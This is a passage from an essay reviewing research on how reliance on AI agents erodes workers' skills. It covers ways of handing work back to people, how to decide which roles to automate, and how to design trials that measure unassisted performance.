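Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind discuss software that divides a large job and assigns the parts to agents and people. They suggest that this software should occasionally give people tasks it would normally give to an agent, purely to maintain their skills. Like Bainbridge, they reason that people left with only the unusual cases will be badly prepared for them.

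They also want the software to demand more from human overseers when it is uncertain, for example by asking them to justify a decision. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it would give people poor practice because they would see the strangest cases and few ordinary ones. To preserve skill, a scheme also has to return some routine work.

For junior staff, the software would track each person's progress and assign tasks just beyond what they can do. The agent would help by supplying a template or an outline and withdraw this support as they improved, combining a hand-back with fading. For example, a junior engineer might first get a database design with two parts missing, and a month later only a description of what the database has to store.

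Tomašev and colleagues don't say how often to return work or how to measure progress, and they haven't tested the idea. Measuring progress may be the harder problem, because a junior engineer may design only a few databases a year, too few to estimate mastery reliably.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is more concerned with the people who supervise agents. It argues that overseeing agents wears away the abilities that oversight requires, and proposes a long list of remedies, including these:

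- People regularly do the underlying task without AI, or alternate between assisted and unassisted versions of it.
- Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.
- At important moments, the software asks a question such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.
- Employers plant errors in the agent's work, and give a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training.
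- Nobody approves work if they benefit from its approval.

The paper recommends combining the remedies because they address different problems. A break helps a tired reviewer but not one who has forgotten how databases work. Only the first remedy on this list clearly keeps people in practice at the whole task. The paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and does not test the combination on people supervising agents.

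### Deciding role by role

An employer could instead decide which jobs to keep with people before installing any agents. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) offers a procedure for this, developed at Santander bank's AI lab. Automation must first produce a net benefit of at least 15%. The employer then scores four risks from 0 to 1: losing know-how that nobody can fully write down, losing the ability to cope when systems fail, breaking future rules on human oversight, and losing trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation.

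They apply it to four invented role profiles:

| Role | Deciding score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice entry | None over the limit | Automate |
| Incident triage | Coping with failures, 0.82 | Keep the human role |
| Coaching managers | Trust, 0.83 | AI assists, a person decides |
| Architecture review | Know-how, 0.80 | Keep the human role |

An ordinary cost comparison would have led to automating all four. A role can pass each test and still fail on a weighted average of the risks, and then the AI does the work while a person supervises.

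The procedure also gives a warning when AI does 80% or more of a process, measured by time. This catches cases where a series of reasonable decisions leaves nobody doing the work. But the procedure gives no warning if regulations require a person to take part at any step. Someone who only supervises that step could satisfy the rule even after forgetting how to do the rest of the process.

The researchers expect the risk to know-how to rise by 0.03 a year as AI handles routine cases, so a role that scores 0.62 today would reach 0.71 in three years. The procedure would approve automation now and require another review in three years, when much of the know-how may be gone. Returning some of the work to people from the start would be safer.

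The weights and limits come from discussions within the lab. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are checking the procedure against past automation decisions but have no results yet. For now, the procedure is most useful as a list of questions to ask before replacing a role.

### What an employer gets for its money

When people do work that an agent does better, the employer gets worse results immediately. *Managing the Human Fallback* models how much of this work a profit-seeking firm would still give to people. The firm sets each worker's *engagement*, meaning how much of the work goes through that person instead of being left to the AI. Suppose the AI gets 90 tasks in 100 right and an engineer gets 70. If involving her moves the result a quarter of the way towards her level, the firm gets 85 right. The firm gives up five correct tasks so that she can do the work better when the AI fails.

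If workers can't change jobs, the firm engages its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and improving their skills adds less to the wage bill. It trains them only to the skill level it wants in a stand-in for the AI, and that level falls as the AI becomes more reliable.

When workers can change employers, a firm can also attract them by offering jobs that build skill. These jobs appeal most to stronger workers, because extra skill raises their future pay the most. The firm may then give more work to engineers who are nearly as good as the AI and less to the weakest.

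The model also shows why reliable AI makes skill harder to maintain:

```
Engagement that keeps skill steady = e / (e + l × f)

e = rate at which skill erodes
l = rate at which people learn
f = how often the AI fails
```

With an erosion rate of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, a worker needs engagement of 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. Required engagement rises as failures become rarer because the main version of the model assumes that people learn only when the AI sometimes fails. Deliberately handing work back avoids this problem, since people can practise even if the AI is working perfectly. In other versions of the model, some learning doesn't depend on failures.

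The model isn't fitted to any firm's data. It also represents reviewing, checking and hands-on work as a single quantity, so an employer can't use it to choose between them.

### What to return

That choice matters because the kinds of work exercise different skills and differ greatly in cost. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and its software team could leave the whole problem to an agent. The team could also return the work in four ways:

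| Work returned | What the person does | Main skill exercised | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | Finds the cause, then plans, writes and tests the fix | All the skills in the task | Nothing, but it takes longest |
| Diagnosis | Finds out why the shop charges twice, and the agent fixes it | Gathering evidence and ruling out causes | Designing and writing the fix |
| Planning decision | Decides whether to block repeat charges on the web page or in the payment system | Comparing options and foreseeing side effects | Finding faults, writing code |
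| Blind review | Judges a proposed fix before seeing the agent's verdict on it | Spotting errors in finished work | Producing a solution |

Diagnosis seems the best task to return first to experienced engineers. In Casner's study, pilots had more trouble with diagnosis than with flying by hand, and in Shen and Tamkin's, programmers who used AI were furthest behind those who didn't on debugging. Diagnosis also has a clear stopping point, because once the engineer finds the cause, they can give it to the agent and let it write the code.

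A blind review is closest to what people who supervise agents already do, and it adds only a few minutes. Committing to a verdict before seeing the agent's opinion also prevents anchoring, the tendency to agree with a recommendation because it came first. But the reviewer must still know enough to judge. An engineer who has never built a payment system may approve a bad fix with or without the agent's opinion.

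Whole tasks suit juniors best, since they still have to learn how the parts fit together. An experienced engineer doing a whole task would spend much of the time writing code that the agent could write in minutes, and the team may not need to protect that skill. No experiment has compared these four kinds of hand-back, so this ranking is a reasonable guess based on which skills people seem to lose.

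### An illustration: one team's week

Suppose a team has three experienced engineers and two juniors, who each work 40 hours a week. The team gets 40 tasks a week, and its agent can do all of them with people reviewing the results. All the numbers here are made up.

The team first sorts the tasks. Six are urgent, so they go straight to the agent. Eight would be hard to undo or check, such as deleting old customer records. The agent does these too, but people can still review them blind. The other 26 suit any kind of hand-back.

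The team returns all or part of ten tasks:

| Work returned | Number | To whom | Hours each, returned | Hours each, otherwise | Extra hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 2 | One to each junior | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Diagnosis | 2 | Experienced engineers, in turn | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Planning decision | 2 | Experienced engineers, in turn | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Blind review | 4 | Everyone, in turn | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

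The hours for a whole task include a senior colleague's review. The total is 17 hours, or 8.5% of the team's 200-hour week. Returning ten whole tasks would have taken 50 hours, or 25%.

A lead engineer chooses the juniors' tasks, looking for one new difficulty in each. For everyone else, the software records when each person last practised each skill and offers a task to whoever has gone longest without practising the skill it requires. If the software returned whichever tasks were most convenient, people might never practise the kind the agent always takes first.

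The team also needs a stop rule:

1. Nobody starts a hand-back on a task that is due within two days or is already affecting customers.
2. If a returned task becomes urgent or takes twice as long as expected, the agent takes over. The person first writes down what they have found.
3. The person later gets the same problem as an exercise, with the agent's answer hidden until they finish.
4. If the team cancels more than half its hand-backs in a month, the manager has to reduce other work or admit that the scheme has stopped.

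The third rule matters because urgent faults most resemble a real emergency. A team that always leaves them to the agent would practise only on non-urgent problems. A time limit on the exercise would restore some of the pressure.

### What employers have tried

Some employers already make people work without AI. Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026), in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, a report from Boston Consulting Group, describe several arrangements:

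- At Shell, junior staff must frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it.
- An Indian bank holds a session without AI on the first Friday of each month, with case studies, design exercises and discussions.
- An American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day contest in which teams build working prototypes without AI.

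Shell's arrangement comes closest to actually returning work to people, because they practise on their own work and at a sensible point in it. Goel and colleagues report better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress towards independence, but give no figures or comparison group. The bank's monthly session may be worthwhile, but a case study gives a loan officer little practice at assessing loans.

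These companies are unusual. In the firm's survey of 70 senior executives, half said they were already seeing people lose skills, but only one company in ten had an organization-wide strategy or specific projects to deal with it.

The website No AI Fridays urges software teams to write code by hand one day a week. The only adopter it names is HTMX, a small web-programming project, and the announcement may be a joke. Atlassian, a software company, has published instructions for a team to spend one day using AI wherever possible and another day without it. The exercise is meant to show where AI is useful, and a single day without AI would do little to preserve a skill.

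No published field trial appears to have returned AI agents' work to some employees and compared their later unassisted performance with that of their colleagues. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies published between 2007 and 2024 and found that few dealt with how human-agent teams develop over the long term.

### Objections

Work returned to people will usually take longer, and some of it will be worse. Choosing tasks that are easy to check and undo limits the harm. The agent can also do the same task separately, so that the team can use the better version and the person can see what they missed. This uses more computing, and people may take less care if they know their version is optional, but it would make practice much safer.

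No AI Fridays replies that if AI makes people so productive, they can easily spare a day. This is partly right, because a team that works one day a week without AI still produces far more than it would with no AI at all. But the more productive AI makes the team, the larger the share of output it gives up compared with competitors that use AI all week. The day without AI reduces weekly output by 10% if AI doubles the team's output, and by 16% if AI makes the team five times as productive.

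The most serious objection is that a competitor can save money now by skipping practice and later hire people whom other firms have trained. *Managing the Human Fallback* offers a partial answer, since good workers may prefer a job that builds their skills. But if this has little effect on which jobs workers choose, the paper's model predicts less investment in skill than if they couldn't change jobs. In the model, even two identical firms can split, with one training people and the other hiring them.

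Regulation could stop firms from saving money this way. Tomašev and colleagues want compulsory checks for sensitive work such as financial transactions, because agents competing on price will otherwise avoid them. They don't propose compulsory practice, but the minimum hours for reactor operators show that a regulator can require it. Requiring practice makes sense when a failure would hurt the public, but it is harder to justify for low-risk products such as photo filters.

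Firms may also return some work to people to save money on AI. Kobie (2026) reports in *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated…* that Amazon, whose AI use is surging, has told its engineers that not every task needs AI. But a firm trying to cut its AI bill has no reason to choose the tasks that keep people skilled.

Practice can also become a formality. Woollaston and colleagues warn that students give superficial answers to get past an AI tutor's questions, and a busy engineer could likewise write "looks fine" in a blind review. Gan and Gan point out that counting course hours or requiring clicks does not show that anyone has learned. People are more likely to take the work seriously if someone will use the result and they find out whether they were right. A manager who sets output targets also has to lower them to allow time for practice, or people will rush the practice.

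Finally, people may resent software that gives them work it could have done itself. Tomašev and colleagues cite research linking algorithmic management in ride-hailing and warehouses to stress and worse jobs, and they want agents to avoid making people feel micromanaged. Keeping a record of everyone's practice could add to the resentment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

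Letting people choose from several suitable tasks might help, and so might having a colleague, rather than the agent, assign the work. The Army pilots in Vogl's experiment understood the situation better when they could accept or refuse a change, but nobody has tested whether engineers would accept enough returned work to stay in practice. An employer should also explain which skill each task is meant to protect, and if it can't, an engineer's resentment of the task is probably justified.

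## Testing whether people can do the work without help

Suppose a company trains new staff to check expense claims with an AI tool that flags suspicious ones. If the staff are catching nearly all the bad claims after a month, their scores don't show whether they have learned to recognise bad claims or are relying on the tool. In the nine-week flight-planning study, students who were nearly perfect with a tablet did badly once they lost it. For this reason, *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (2019), a study of training in which a machine shared control with the learner, left scores from the assisted session out of its analysis.

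Few studies of AI tutors test people properly without the tool. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies, of which ten measured how much people learned. Only one of those ten tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the 88 dealt with something narrower, such as simulating students, and did not claim to show that anyone had learned.

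To find out how a tool affects skill, a tester has to compare people who practised in different ways and then took the same unassisted test. A large gap between scores with and without the tool isn't evidence of harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) gives a made-up example in which people are 20 percentage points more accurate when they have the tool. Later, without it, people who practised with the tool and people who practised alone both score 70%, while those who didn't practise score 60%. Practising with the tool taught people as much as practising alone, even though the tool still adds 20 points.

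### A test procedure

1. Test everyone without help before practice begins.
2. Randomly assign people to three groups. The first gets constant help, the second gets help that fades (or work that comes back at intervals), and the third does the same tasks with no help.
3. Have all three groups practise for the same time, with the same feedback on their answers. Record how much help each person uses.
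4. Switch the tool off and test everyone immediately.
5. Test everyone again after a delay, still without the tool.
6. Give everyone an unfamiliar task that needs the same skill, also without the tool.

Comparing a group whose help fades with a group that gets constant help shows whether fading is better. A third group that practises without the tool shows whether people would have learned more without it. This group has to do real practice, because almost any training looks effective compared with none. If working without help would be dangerous, all three groups can practise in a simulator.

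Random assignment matters because testers who sort people into groups by hand can balance the groups only on what they have measured. *Beyond Access* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers sorted 50 statistics students by hand into three groups with similar early scores. The groups could still have differed in motivation. It is safer to sort people by baseline score and then assign those at each level to groups at random.

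Each test needs new questions of similar difficulty. Trattner suggests rotating them, so that the questions some people get at baseline are the ones others get in the delayed test. Otherwise, an easier final test could look like learning. He gives 7 to 14 days as an example delay, with later tests for tools that people use repeatedly at work. For an operator, the delay should be at least as long as the longest likely gap between practice sessions.

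For the expense checkers, the unfamiliar task might be checking supplier invoices. Without one, a tester can mistake a narrow gain for a broad one. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, the tutor raised scores on practised skills by 9 percentage points but had no detectable effect on a harder challenge question.

The tester should also decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose that is 5 points, and the faded group scores 1 point below the constant-help group. If the confidence interval runs from 4 points below to 2 above, the two methods can be treated as equal. If it runs from 9 below to 7 above, the result is inconclusive, even though the difference is "not significant" in both cases.

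Detecting a modest difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 people in each group, more than most single workplaces can provide. A small team could randomise skills instead of people, so that each person gets fading help with half the skills and constant help with the rest. This works only if practising one skill doesn't improve the others.

### Isolating the effect of adaptation

If the faded group does better, that may be only because it got less help, and adapting the help may have added nothing. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) has a similar problem. It compared students who got automatic hints when software predicted they needed them with students who got no automatic hints, so it cannot separate the effect of the hints' timing from the effect of their number.

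A yoked control, like the one in Bailey's brain-wave experiment, separates the two by pairing people up and giving one a copy of the other's help. For example, Ana's software might respond to her performance by stopping its flags after her twentieth claim and restarting them after her thirtieth. Ben's software would then do the same after his twentieth and thirtieth claims, however he is doing. Any consistent difference between people in Ana's position and people in Ben's then comes from matching the help to the person.

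Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, used this design with three groups of 12 people doing a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. In the first group, each person's brain waves triggered the switches. The second group got copies of those schedules, and the third got a similar number of switches at random times. Average tracking error was 8.55 in the first group, 11.06 in the second and 10.45 in the third, which suggests that the timing of the switches mattered as well as their number. But these errors were measured in sessions with the automation running, so they don't show whether any group kept more skill.

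Yoking can fail if the people in a pair are too alike. In *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* (Faber, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2024), 62 medical students played six emergencies in a simulation game. The software turned on or off a detailed checklist and instructions for using the equipment, depending on how the student had done in the previous emergency. Adaptive and yoked students did not differ significantly in the game or in live tests with a manikin up to 12 weeks later.

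But in 64.9% of the emergencies, the yoked students happened to get the same help the adaptive system would have given them, so only about a third of the emergencies could reveal a difference. If matched help added 10 points each time, the groups would differ by about 3.5 points on average, and detecting that would take roughly eight times as many people as detecting a 10-point difference. A pilot study can show how often the schedules will coincide. Pairing people of different abilities, or giving the software more than two settings for each kind of help, would make them coincide less often.

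A yoked control also gets help at bad times, which may do harm. If adaptive help outperforms this control, that shows well-timed help is better than badly timed help. A designer choosing between adaptive software and a sensible fixed schedule needs a study that includes a group on the fixed schedule.

### Two trials that took the AI away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three online experiments. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and people had three more problems to do alone. The control group did all 15 without AI. Anyone could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

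The second experiment added a pretest and gave the control group a sidebar too, containing solutions they had already seen, which also disappeared before the test. The third used reading comprehension. These are the results for the last three problems in each experiment, after the AI had gone:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
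|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve that many without knowing any fractions. Together with an attention check, this removed 41 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the exclusions could matter. The second experiment is the better guide because it used the pretest to exclude people and lost similar shares of both groups.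 It found a gap of 6 points instead of 16.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how they had used it:

| Reported use | People | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | – |

People chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not be what made some of them do worse. Those who asked for hints may have been keener or better at fractions to begin with. The pretest scores were similar, but three easy problems can't measure differences in ability very well. The people who didn't use the AI scored 89%, while the control group, who also worked without AI, scored 77%. The most likely explanation is that the non-users were already more capable or motivated, and the same could be true of the people who asked for hints.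 To find out, researchers would have to randomly give some people an assistant that only gives answers and others one that only gives hints.

These experiments suggest that a short period of constant help can leave people doing worse immediately after it ends. They don't test fading, because everyone in the AI group had full help until it suddenly stopped. A test of fading would add a group whose assistant gave full solutions at first, then hints, then nothing by the last practice problem.

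Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms were allowed to use AI. On an unassisted test immediately afterwards, they scored 6.7 percentage points higher than students in the other rooms, who averaged 56.3%. About a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead on new questions. Each gain equals 0.27 standard deviations.

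Some of the first gain may come from cheating, which was about 13 points more common among students who had been allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain.

They also used chat logs to separate students who mostly had the AI do the work from those who used it to help them do the work themselves. These are the differences from students without AI, in standard deviations:

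| Use of AI | Essay quality, with AI | Essay quality a week later, without AI | First test | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To do the work | +0.54 | +0.02 | +0.33 | +0.19 |
| To help with the work | +0.05 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.29 |

Students who had the AI do the work did better on the first essays, but that advantage had vanished a week later. A teacher who graded only the first essays would have missed this. However, these students chose how to use the AI, as did the people who asked Liu's assistant for hints. The later gains in the second row are also too uncertain to show that the approach in that row works better.

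The two trials' results are compatible because the trials tested different situations. Liu's participants were mostly practising skills they already had, and the AI could do the whole task for them. Contractor and Reyes's students were learning unfamiliar material, and most often asked the AI to explain it. These students also spent about as long learning as students without AI, whereas students at home might use AI to finish sooner. Neither trial had a group whose help faded.

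### Scoring people who check a machine's work

For checking tasks, counting the errors people catch is not enough, because anyone can catch more by flagging more. A tester also has to count *false alarms*, the correct items that people wrongly flag. Signal-detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well someone can tell good items from bad:

```
Sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
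```

The hit rate is the share of bad items the person catches. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.05) is −1.645.

Suppose the company tests its expense checkers without the tool, before they start using it and again six months later. Each test has 1,000 claims, 100 of them bad:

| | Before | Six months later |
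|---|---|---|
| Bad claims caught | 75 of 100 (0.75) | 80 of 100 (0.80) |
| Good claims wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 (0.05) | 180 of 900 (0.20) |
| Sensitivity | 0.674 + 1.645 = 2.32 | 0.842 + 0.842 = 1.68 |

The staff have become more suspicious and worse at telling good claims from bad. They catch five more bad claims, so a manager who looked only at the first row would think they had improved. With their old sensitivity, they could have caught about 93 of the bad claims while wrongly flagging the same 180 good ones.

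The formula assumes that good and bad claims vary equally in how suspicious they look. The test also needs many bad claims, because with only 20, each miss lowers the hit rate by 5 percentage points.

Staff who will keep using the tool also need to be tested with it switched on and mistakes planted in its output. The unassisted test measures whether they can spot a bad claim, but not whether they still look for one when the tool marks a claim as correct. Trattner recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. If the tool is right 95% of the time, someone who accepts all its output will score 95% overall and catch none of its mistakes.

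### Faults that mislead

Dropout can make practising without help look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 people practise without help, and the 30 who struggle most quit. The other 70 average 70% on the delayed test, but the 30 would have averaged 40%, so the whole group would have averaged 61%. If nobody quits the constant-help group and it also averages 61%, practising without help will seem 9 points better when the two methods are equally effective. The usual signs of this bias are that one group lost more people than another, or that those who stayed had higher baseline scores than those who left. Bias is still possible when losses are equal, since different kinds of people may have left each group. Contractor and Reyes largely avoided the problem by paying students $50 for attending both sessions but $5 for attending only the first, and 96.7% of them came back.

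Taking a test is also practice, so it can raise scores on later tests. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, average scores on one type of question rose from 15% before the tutoring to 64% afterwards, although the tutoring didn't cover it. Having seen a similar question in the pretest may explain part of the rise. Signs of this effect are improvement in every group, including people who did no practice, or bigger gains on repeated questions than on new ones. An immediate test can also raise scores on the delayed one. To check, a tester can have a random half of each group skip the immediate test. If that half does worse on the delayed test, taking the immediate test helped the other half.

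A missing delayed test is harder to spot, because the immediate scores may look good. The problem appears only when someone adds a later test and the gap between groups shrinks, disappears or reverses. The trial of CoMeT, the programming tutor, had no later test. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) followed students for seven weeks after an AI-assisted session that could raise their initial understanding. How much the students retained depended on how they practised afterwards, which an immediate test could not have shown.

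People who have just lost a helpful tool may try less hard, which lowers their scores even if their skill hasn't declined. Signs of reduced effort are more skipped questions, very quick answers and scores that drop as the test goes on. In Liu's first experiment, the AI group's solve rate on the final problems was 16 percentage points lower than the control group's. Among the problems people attempted, the gap was about 11 points (71% against 82%), so skipping may account for some of the difference. This comparison is rough because people probably skip the problems they find hardest.

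Liu and colleagues didn't pay for correct answers, whereas Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for each one. A tester could pay a random half of each group for correct answers. If the gap between the groups closes among the people who are paid, the lower-scoring group probably still has the skill but was making less effort, which may also be true of the Polish colonoscopy doctors. An employer still has a problem if workers with the skill won't make the effort when the tool fails.
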